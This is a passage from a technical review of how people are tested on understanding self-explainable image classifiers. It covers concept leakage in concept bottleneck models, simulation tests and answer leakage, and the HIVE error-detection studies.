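Researchers still use such scales. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes as post-hoc explanations, had participants rate the similarity between prototype and input from 1 to 5.

### Finding the matching region

Ratings and preferences are weak tests because they have no wrong answers. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used a task with a correct answer. The DisParQ method describes an image by its parts. It assigns every patch to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, using at most 16 concepts per image, and a classifier can then use that description. The researchers compared DisParQ with PIP-Net, a prototype model, and CFM, which learns concepts from a network trained on images and text.

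The participants were 120 people recruited online. Each saw the patches that activated a concept most strongly, next to a new image with four lettered regions, and had to choose the region the concept corresponded to or "None of the above." The correct answer was the region where the model itself located the concept. Everyone answered seven of these questions for each method without knowing which method was which. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% at most.

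| Method | All images | CUB | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69 | 65 | 73 | 69 |
| PIP-Net | 60 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| CFM | 52 | 50 | 57 | 49 |

PartImageNet contains images of everyday animals and objects with their parts marked. All three methods scored well above chance, and DisParQ scored significantly higher overall than the other two. On CUB, the dataset most prototype models were built for, DisParQ did no better than PIP-Net.

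The same people also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently the patches of a concept showed the same visual feature, and these ratings didn't match their performance on the task. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods about equally low but found the right region 16 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. On CUB, they rated DisParQ's concepts significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but found the region about equally often. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge on a varied dataset. The rating and the task involved different questions, but the results still clearly show the problem with rating scales, because someone with only the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which images DisParQ helps with.

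DisParQ's 69% isn't comparable with TesNet's 43%, because picking the most likely of four regions is easier than finding a match convincing. A participant may choose the head only because the other three regions are a wing, a tail and a foot. The task shows that people know which region the model uses, but not that they know which property of the head produced the match. Participants would also miss the compression artefacts that distorted ProtoPNet's matches in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

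### Random names as a control

When a concept has a name, researchers can ask people whether the name fits. But people may agree with almost any name, so it helps to know how often they would accept a meaningless one.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) includes such a control. It uses concept embedding models (CEMs), a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector rather than a single number. The paper's method searches these vectors for finer concepts that nobody labelled, so a model trained on "contains vegetables" may also distinguish onions from carrots. For ImageNet, an automatic procedure named each discovered sub-concept with the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000.

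Twenty participants judged whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent concept. They said that it was, or that the two were the same, 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for words drawn at random from the same list. They also judged whether an image that the method had labelled with a sub-concept showed the thing named. They said yes for 54.8% of these images and 0.9% of random ones.

The controls rule out the possibility that people say yes to everything, but they are very easy to pass, since hardly anyone will accept a random word as a kind of vegetable. Calling the onion concept "carrots" would be a harder and more useful control, because names that are almost right are the ones that would mislead a user. The image question is more informative than the other question, which people can answer from the words alone. On the image question, participants said no to 38.7% of the labelled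 images. Hill and colleagues recruited mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, who may have been more willing than strangers to see what they were meant to see.

### Concept leakage

The concepts in a standard CBM need this kind of test even though people name them. A user who knows what a curved beak is can look for one, but the model's "curved beak" score may also carry information that the name doesn't convey. Researchers call this concept leakage.

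Suppose bird species A and B are equally common and half the birds in each have curved beaks, so beak shape doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose also that g gives curved beaks a score of 0.91 in species A and 0.89 in species B, and straight beaks 0.11 in A and 0.09 in B. A user correctly reads both 0.91 and 0.89 as "almost certainly curved". But the second decimal differs between the species, and a sufficiently flexible f can learn to use it to identify them.

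*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with mutual information, I(a; b), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Concept-task leakage compares what the predicted concept ĉ_i and the true concept c_i reveal about the label y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at a concept. With two equally likely species it is 1 bit. The true beak shape reveals 0 bits and the predicted score reveals 1, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second measure, inter-concept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts:

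ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)))

It is above zero if, for instance, the beak score reveals more about wing colour than real beaks do.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concept-task leakage for four designs, with one training run each. Leakage was 0.052 for a CBM, 0.098 for a CEM, 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, and 0.0017 for ECBM. ECBM's leakage is so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it doesn't need to encode extra information about the label in them. A low leakage figure is therefore reassuring only if the model uses the concepts it displays.

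*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues' results give a rough estimate for CUB. They found that published CBMs were more than 30 points more accurate than classifiers given the individual annotations, though noise in the annotations accounts for an unknown part of that gap.

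Participants can't detect leakage by looking at the scores, so tests for it examine the model instead.

### Species-level labels in CUB

Much of the trouble with CUB starts with the labels. The original dataset lists 312 attributes for each photograph, judged by a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Where one worker ticked a red belly, another might tick "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow photograph that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left the 112 that most CBMs use.

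Koh and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as hidden parts and differences between males and females or young and adult birds. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that the vote improves overall performance but may make a model less fair in some cases. For example, if most photographs of a species show brightly coloured males, the vote assigns the males' colours to the brown females too.

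The species labels match the individual annotations only about 82% of the time, often because the part isn't visible or the bird doesn't look like most of its species. Some annotations are plainly wrong, such as body and tail attributes ticked for a photograph that shows only a head. But careless annotators are not the main reason for the mismatch. The workers also recorded how certain they were, and when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the "definitely" answers, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%.

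Concept accuracy is the usual measure of whether a CBM has learned its concepts, but a near-perfect score on CUB is therefore a warning sign. A model that reports only what the photograph shows would score about 82%, while one that identifies the species and outputs that species' labels can score 100% without using the beak. The same labels would also distort a study with people, because a participant who says that no beak is visible would be marked wrong. Researchers who want to know whether people and a CBM agree should collect fresh judgements of each photograph and let people answer that they can't see the part.

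Another way to check a concept is to hide the part it names. If the "striped wing" score depends on the wing, covering the wing should change it. Saralajew and colleagues cite earlier experiments on CUB in which masking changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a ProbCBM by at most 3.5 points, whether the masked part was relevant or not. In another experiment, the scores of CBMs trained without human concept labels kept 87–90% of their value after the region was removed. In Saralajew and colleagues' own test, CEM scores also barely changed. They also found that a CEM's labels can't be reconstructed from the scores it displays, because some of the information about the species is in the underlying vectors, which the user never sees.

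Restricting the network to small patches, as BagNet does, removes much of the surplus. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted species from the concept scores alone, this restriction reduced accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. It also shows which patch a score came from, but someone still has to check that the patch is the right one, since many of these local scores relied on the head.

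### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers have been too quick to condemn leakage. Few real datasets list every concept that the task requires. If nobody annotated "scales", a model that can use only the annotated concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it predicts those concepts. In experiments on CUB with fewer and fewer concepts, the CBMs whose training limited leakage lost the most accuracy. A usable model may therefore need some leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign if users can still correct the concepts effectively.

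This seems right about accuracy, but it is less persuasive about what a user can learn from reading the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage prevents users from fully reconstructing the model's reasoning, but replies that any model with an incomplete set of concepts has this limitation, leaky or not. A strict CBM doesn't have it. If f receives only clean yes-or-no values for a few concepts, its labels will be wrong more often, but a user can work out how each label follows from those values. Leakage improves accuracy but makes the labels harder to trace in this way. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage need not be harmful and that CUB's concepts are incomplete. Before calling a case benign, they want to know where the extra information comes from and whether the scores still depend on the parts they name.

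## Testing whether people can predict the model's output

People may accept a classifier's matches or concepts and still be unable to predict which label it will assign. Simulation tests measure how well people make this prediction, scoring each answer against the model's output rather than the true label.

### The two procedures

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a procedure for each kind of simulation. Their forward test has four phases:

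1. Participants study 16 inputs with the true label and the model's prediction for each, but no explanations.
2. In a baseline round, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from the baseline round again.

The result is the change in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4. Participants don't see explanations of the test inputs, so they have to apply what they learned from the examples.

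The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and they predict the model's output for the edited version. In the second, they do the same but also see an explanation of the original prediction. If the model classifies birds, for example, they might read that the red crown contributed most to "red-bellied woodpecker" and then predict whether the model's output would change if the crown were brown.

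Both tests must be designed so that people can't score well while ignoring the model. If a bird classifier is right 90% of the time, a good birdwatcher can predict 90% of its outputs by naming the species. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that naming the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edit had a 50% chance of changing the model's prediction.

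They tried the procedures on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the five kinds of explanation came from a self-explainable classifier, a prototype model adapted from ProtoPNet. It gives each class c the similarity of its closest prototype:

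score_c = max over prototypes p of class c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

Here g(x) is the network's internal representation of the input. Participants saw the closest prototype, the score, and up to six words or attributes that mattered most for the match. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had explanations. Baseline accuracy averaged 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

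| Explanation | What it consists of | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights from a simple model fitted around one input | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype model | The closest prototype and the features behind the match | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that flips the prediction | −0.92 | +2.48 |
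| Composite | All of the above | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the prototype model's gain of 9.53 points was statistically significant (p = 0.032), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 18 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by task instead, the only significant gain was 11.25 points for LIME on the income data. They made 20 comparisons in all, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

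Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not the forward test because explanations may be useful only beside the input they explain. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 explanations, and some said this was difficult. One item in the counterfactual test started from the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had wrongly called positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny". The prototype explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the important words, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. With prototype or LIME explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six without them.

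Practice could also account for some of the improvement. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, because every participant answered the same items first without explanations and then with them. No group repeated the test without explanations. Scores on the counterfactual test rose with all five methods, by 6 points on average, as they would with a practice effect. The prototype model's advantage over the average method was only about 3.5 points. Randomly assigning people to a group with explanations or a group without them avoids the problem but requires more participants.

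Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict the output correctly.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the original version of forward simulation, people see the explanation for an input while predicting the model's output on it. This makes the test easy to run, but the explanation may contain the answer, a problem researchers call answer leakage. LIME, for instance, displays the probability that the model assigns to its prediction.

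The third experiment in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* probably has this problem. Participants saw a photograph and the ten prototypes that responded to it most strongly, in order of strength. Each prototype was shown with the region it matched, its class, and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the strongest prototype and proportionally lower for the rest. Numbers replaced the class names so that knowing about birds or cars would not help. Participants then guessed the number of the class the model predicted.

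Across 607 such displays, they correctly predicted 96.01% of ProtoPNet's decisions, 92.86% of TesNet's, 89.92% of Deformable ProtoPNet's, 85.40% of SPARROW's and 48.77% of ProtoPool's. Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people can understand how every method except ProtoPool reaches a decision.

Suppose the ten prototypes belong to classes 17, 17, 42, 17, 17, 17, 8, 17, 17 and 42. Anyone would guess 17, even without seeing the pictures. The instructions also told participants that the AI chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, so the species it chooses will tend to be the most common one in the list. In the earlier experiment, workers accepted only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches, so participants probably didn't need the matches to predict 96% of its decisions. Each of ProtoPool's shared prototypes came with three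 class numbers, so participants had up to 30 numbers to count, and there was presumably often no class that was clearly the most common.

Counting classes partly matches how ProtoPNet works, because the model adds up the evidence for each class. The high score shows that this last step is simple enough for people to follow. But the sum depends on an earlier step, in which the model calculates how similar each region is to each prototype, and participants were given the results of that step. A control group that saw only the class numbers and confidences would show how much the pictures contributed to the score.

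The choice of sample also favoured the models. Nobody can inspect all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes, so Davoodi and colleagues recomputed each decision from the ten strongest and kept only the cases where the label stayed the same. It did for most bird photographs with ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, but for only 12% with ProtoPool, and only 39% even with 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes. ProtoPool's score of 48.77% therefore leaves out most of its decisions about birds, and ten prototypes would have been a misleading explanation of those decisions.

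### Adjusting the score for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that takes leakage into account. It requires three predictions of each output: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the benefit of the explanation separately for leaking and non-leaking cases:

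benefit = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input alone)

LAS = ½ × (benefit in leaking cases + benefit in non-leaking cases)

An imaginary test has 100 bird photographs, 80 of which have leaking explanations. For those 80, people predict 100% of the outputs correctly with the explanation and 70% without it, a benefit of 30 points. For the other 20, they predict 50% with the explanation and 60% without it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 90%, a gain of 22 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is ½ × (30 − 10) = 10 points. The overall gain doesn't show that the explanations made people's predictions less accurate on average when they didn't give the answer away.

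Hase and colleagues tested the score on written explanations, using a language model to make the predictions. On a set of common-sense questions, its predictions were correct 92.31% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.11% with explanations written by people. But LAS was −1.31 points for the system's explanations and 14.73 for the human ones, so raw accuracy ranked the two in the wrong order. Three of the researchers also made the predictions themselves for 600 items. Their results agreed fairly well with the language model's on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less well on how much an explanation helped with a given item (0.29).

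Leakage isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked, since a good reason for an answer usually points to it. People also seem to like explanations that leak. When crowdworkers rated explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the output.

The adjustment only partly corrects for leakage. Among the leaking cases, an explanation that just states the answer still gets credit whenever the input alone was not enough, as in the 30-point benefit above, so the two benefits are worth reporting separately. The non-leaking group can also be very small. If the 607 prototype displays were divided evenly among the five methods and 96% of ProtoPNet's leaked, only about five of its cases would be left for testing whether the explanations did anything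 besides give away the answer.

Some recent studies still report scores without an adjustment. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ECO-Concept, a self-explainable text classifier that learns its own concepts and highlights the words associated with each. Participants who saw the explanation while predicting the classifier's output were right 98.3% of the time for beer reviews and 86.7% for news articles, compared with 80.8% and 70.8% for people who had no explanation.

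People also predicted the output of ProtoTEx, a prototype model for text, well on the beer reviews (95.0%), but they were less confident with its explanations than with none (4.28 against 4.52). Sun and colleagues attribute this to confusing explanations. If the explanations were confusing, it is odd that people could nearly always predict the output. Both results would make sense if the explanations contained a cue to the answer.

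Replacing class names with numbers does not prevent leakage either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people and hid the class names. They found that an "explanation" that merely named the class beat every real concept explanation. They recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden labels.

### Withholding the explanation during the test

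Colin and colleagues avoided leakage by showing explanations only while people were learning. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, most groups also saw heatmaps from one of six post-hoc methods. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, which had nothing to do with the model. Each person took part in one condition and could look back at the training images during the test, so they had less to remember.

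The utility of an explanation after K training images is a ratio:

Utility_K = accuracy after K images with explanations / accuracy after K images without

One of the tasks used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. The table shows GradCAM's utility, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training images seen | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with GradCAM (%) | Utility |
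|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.7 | 77.6 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 1.29 |
| 15 | 62.9 | 84.1 | 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues define overall utility as the area under the curve of these ratios, which here equals their average, 1.34. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The control heatmaps scored 0.95, so the benefit didn't come from having something extra to look at.

The ratio is convenient for ranking explanations on one task, but it doesn't allow comparisons between tasks. If people reach 62.9% without help, a perfect explanation would score 1.59. On a second task, telling the leaves of two plant families apart, people reached 78.6% without explanations by the end, so the highest possible ratio was 1.27. An explanation can have a lower utility on the leaf task just because people needed it less.

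GradCAM was the best method on the huskies and wolves. On the leaves, three other methods were significantly better than the baseline, but GradCAM was not. No method helped on a third task, which used two kinds of fox that the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. A heatmap can direct someone to a fox's ears, but the person still has to work out how the ears differ between the two species.

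Hiding the explanation during the test can make people's predictions less accurate. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The explanations approximated the network with a decision tree, a list of weights or both. Participants made predictions both with the explanation on the screen and without it. Having to rely on memory significantly reduced their accuracy with trees but not with weights. A test that hides the explanation therefore partly measures how memorable the explanation is, which matters little if users will always have it in front of them.

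Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used a more demanding form of counterfactual simulation, in which participants had to choose one attribute and change it as little as possible to flip the network's output. They did worse at this than at forward simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, because guessing gives 50% accuracy in a forward test with two classes, while a random edit can be wrong in many ways. But it makes sense that this task is harder, because participants have to reason backwards from the desired output to an input that would produce it.

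For most self-explainable classifiers, the version of the counterfactual test used by Hase and Bansal looks like the best compromise. Participants keep the explanation in view, as real users would, but the explanation can't simply state the answer because it belongs to a different input. A CBM is particularly easy to test this way. Participants could see a bird's concept values and predicted species, then say what the model would predict if the chest were plain instead of striped.

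### A transparent model against a black box

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether a simple, visible computation helps people predict a model, follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. The model was a linear regression that estimated the prices of New York apartments, and the explanation was its entire formula. The regression adds up weighted features in the same way that the last layer of a typical CBM adds up weighted concepts, although it is not a classifier.

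The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Every participant saw the same apartments with the same eight facts about each. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation of the model differed between groups. This avoids comparing models that differ in accuracy.

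Participants first saw 10 apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The simulation error was |m − u|, the absolute difference between the model's prediction m and the participant's guess u.

Errors were smallest among people who saw the weights of the two-feature model and largest among people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model, who did worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterwards, though it appeared in the first two experiments. They think the eight weights overwhelmed people. The bird CBM of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts with a separate set of weights for each of 200 species, so showing users the whole computation could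 easily make it harder for them to predict the label. An interface might avoid this by showing only the few concepts that matter most, but it would have the same problem as the ten-prototype displays, because the omitted concepts may change the decision.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model better. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But their estimates would have been more accurate on average if they had followed the model exactly.

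The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not see any weights, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the mistake. The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result.

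Two further experiments suggest that this happened because people who were busy with the formula paid less attention to the apartment. When participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who saw the weights became better at correcting it. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A good result in a simulation test is therefore no evidence that users will catch the model's errors, and a display that helps them predict its output may make those errors harder to catch.

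### Computed correctness as a substitute for a human test

Simulation tests are slower and more expensive than computing a score for how faithful an explanation is. Researchers call such a score correctness, faithfulness or fidelity, and they often assume that people will understand a model better if its explanations score higher. Colin and colleagues compared the utility of the heatmap methods they tested with a common faithfulness score, which is computed by deleting the pixels that each heatmap marks as important. They found no sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful, and some of the methods with the best scores helped people least. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

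*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations. Its 200 participants looked at curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among random rises and falls of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look. The study used no real model, so the researchers knew exactly which region determined the class. They shifted the heatmap sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that region.

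Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants had the heatmap throughout, but the heatmap alone did not reveal the answer, because the position of the peak or valley was unrelated to the class. They had to examine the curve beneath it and work out the rule.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Participants who could name the rule |
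|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret these results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

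The flat part of the curve is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. At 70% correctness, people's accuracy was only 4.4 points above guessing, so even a fall to 50% accuracy would have been smaller than the 10 points the test ruled out. An easier task, on which people still did well at 70% correctness, might show accuracy continuing to decline. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the poorer heatmaps gave people too little information or drew their attention to the wrong place.

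Average scores don't show how differently people responded to the same explanation. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Fewer participants succeeded when the heatmaps were less correct, and at 70% and 55% correctness nobody scored above 75%. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could describe the rule. Some of the other 11 may have known it without being able to put it into words, but researchers who want to know whether people understand the model, and not just whether they can predict its output, should also ask them to describe what it does. Asking people whether they understand is less useful. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group scored barely above chance.

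People given the 70% and 55% heatmaps learned almost nothing from them, which supports using a computed score to reject badly wrong explanations. However, the results don't show that a small improvement in the score helps users. The percentages refer to overlap with a known region, which is rarely available for real models. The usual deletion-based scores measure something different, so a deletion-based score of 0.85 does not correspond to the 85% condition.

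Self-explainable classifiers also need to be tested with people. ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles, for example, mark the wrong region, like a heatmap shifted to one side. Developers can correct the rectangles without participants, but only a test with people can show whether someone looking at the right region will work out what the model uses there.

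## Testing whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones

Tests of error detection score people's answers against the true label, not the model's output. The best-known example for image classifiers is HIVE, which Kim and colleagues ran in 2022. Pardyl and colleagues modelled their 2026 region-finding task on HIVE.

### HIVE's design

HIVE consists of 19 studies with 50 participants each, all recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each study pairs one method with one task. Kim and colleagues tested GradCAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on CUB bird images. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet on ImageNet.

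In the agreement task, participants see an image with the explanation for one prediction and rate, on a four-point scale, how confident they are that the prediction is right or wrong. They do this for ten images, five of which the model got right, so a participant who accepts every prediction scores 50%.

In the distinction task, participants see four explanations for the same image, each supporting a different class, and pick the correct class. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. If the model's prediction was right, the four classes are the ones it scored highest, but if it was wrong, they are its top three and the true class. Kim and colleagues treat this as their main task because people who must compare four explanations can't just accept the one they are shown.

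Participants never see the class names, since anyone who recognised a goldfinch could otherwise pick "goldfinch" and ignore the explanation. Hiding the names also rules out a label-only condition, because people without an explanation would have no basis for answering. Kim and colleagues therefore compare scores with chance. HIVE measures how much an explanation reveals by itself, which may differ from what it adds when people can also see the label.

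The prototype models' explanations needed simplifying. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the prototypes and the regions they matched, in random order and without similarity scores or weights. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, so participants in its distinction task judged only the last two nodes on the path, which lead to four possible species.

### Judging one prediction at a time

The table shows the agreement results for birds. The first two columns of figures are HIVE's percentages. The last two are calculations from those group means and don't appear in HIVE.

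| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Balanced accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 52.6 | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 59.8 | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 51.6 | 0.09 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions that people accept and the share of wrong predictions that they reject. ProtoPNet's participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and rejected 46.4% of the wrong ones, so their balanced accuracy is (73.2 + 46.4) / 2 = 59.8%.

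The sensitivity d′ comes from signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, also applies to people who monitor AI systems for problems. It separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general willingness to say yes:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The measure d′ is Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the share of correct predictions that people accept and F is the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For ProtoPNet, d′ is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones. At a d′ of 1, someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting judges about 69% of predictions correctly. A cautious person who accepts 50% of correct and 31% of wrong predictions has the same d′, about 0.5, as a trusting person who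 accepts 84% and 69%.

Calculating d′ for each participant and then averaging is better than calculating it from group means, which tend to understate it when people differ in how readily they accept predictions. But with only five correct and five wrong predictions each, some participants will accept every correct prediction or every wrong one, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, so that five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92.

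With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that explanations can create trust in a model even when it is wrong. But their data can't show that the explanations caused this, because people may have assumed that the AI was usually right.

Participants judging ProtoTree's predictions did no better than chance. They scored 52.8%, also no better than chance, in a second version of the study that asked them to find the first step they disagreed with. The tree format probably wasn't the problem, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple fruit-sorting tree.

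ProtoPNet's lead over GradCAM may have little to do with how ProtoPNet reaches its predictions. Its explanation includes photographs of the predicted species, because its prototypes come from such photographs, while GradCAM's heatmap shows only the bird being classified. In another version of the task, described in HIVE's supplementary material, GradCAM and BagNet users also saw three photographs of the predicted class. On birds, GradCAM users' balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, level with that of ProtoPNet users, and BagNet users' rose to 64.0%. GradCAM users still accepted 63.2% of the wrong predictions. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet without the extra photographs, balanced accuracy was 57.8% with GradCAM and 50.8% with BagNet.

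### Choosing among four predictions

The methods rank in a different order on the distinction task. Kim and colleagues also asked GradCAM and BagNet users which class they thought the model had predicted. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset and method | True class, model right | True class, model wrong | Model's output, model right | Model's output, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
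| CUB, GradCAM | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| CUB, BagNet | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 54.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 33.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 51.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4 | 26.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

GradCAM, the only post-hoc method, was close to useless in the agreement task on birds, but it did best on the images that the model classified correctly. This is probably because the true class of those images is also the model's prediction, so participants could find it by identifying that prediction, without judging whether it was right.

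GradCAM's display made it fairly easy to identify the model's output. In the distinction task, Kim and colleagues scaled the four heatmaps together, so a class with stronger evidence looked redder. In the agreement task, they scaled each heatmap separately, which removed the cue. This explanation fits the results for misclassified birds, where GradCAM users identified the model's output 53.6% of the time but the true species only 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. Their score of 71.2% is therefore closer to a forward-simulation result in which the display leaked the answer than to evidence that they could detect errors.

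ProtoPNet users had no such cue because the display left out the similarity scores. They had to rely on how alike the patches looked, and they tended to choose the species whose prototypes they had rated as more similar. Their score of 54.5% is well above chance, but each participant saw just four images, all of which the model had classified correctly. ProtoTree's participants also saw only correctly classified images. They had to get two yes-or-no judgements right, so if the two were independent and equally hard, a score of 33.8% means they got each judgement right about 58% of the time. For both prototype models, only the agreement task tests whether people notice errors.

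BagNet always predicts the class with the most activated heatmap, but only half of the participants' answers identified that class when the model was right. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for its leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Telling participants what the ImageNet photographs showed didn't help. Their scores on correctly classified images went from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet.

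### Heatmap scores and the price of an explanation

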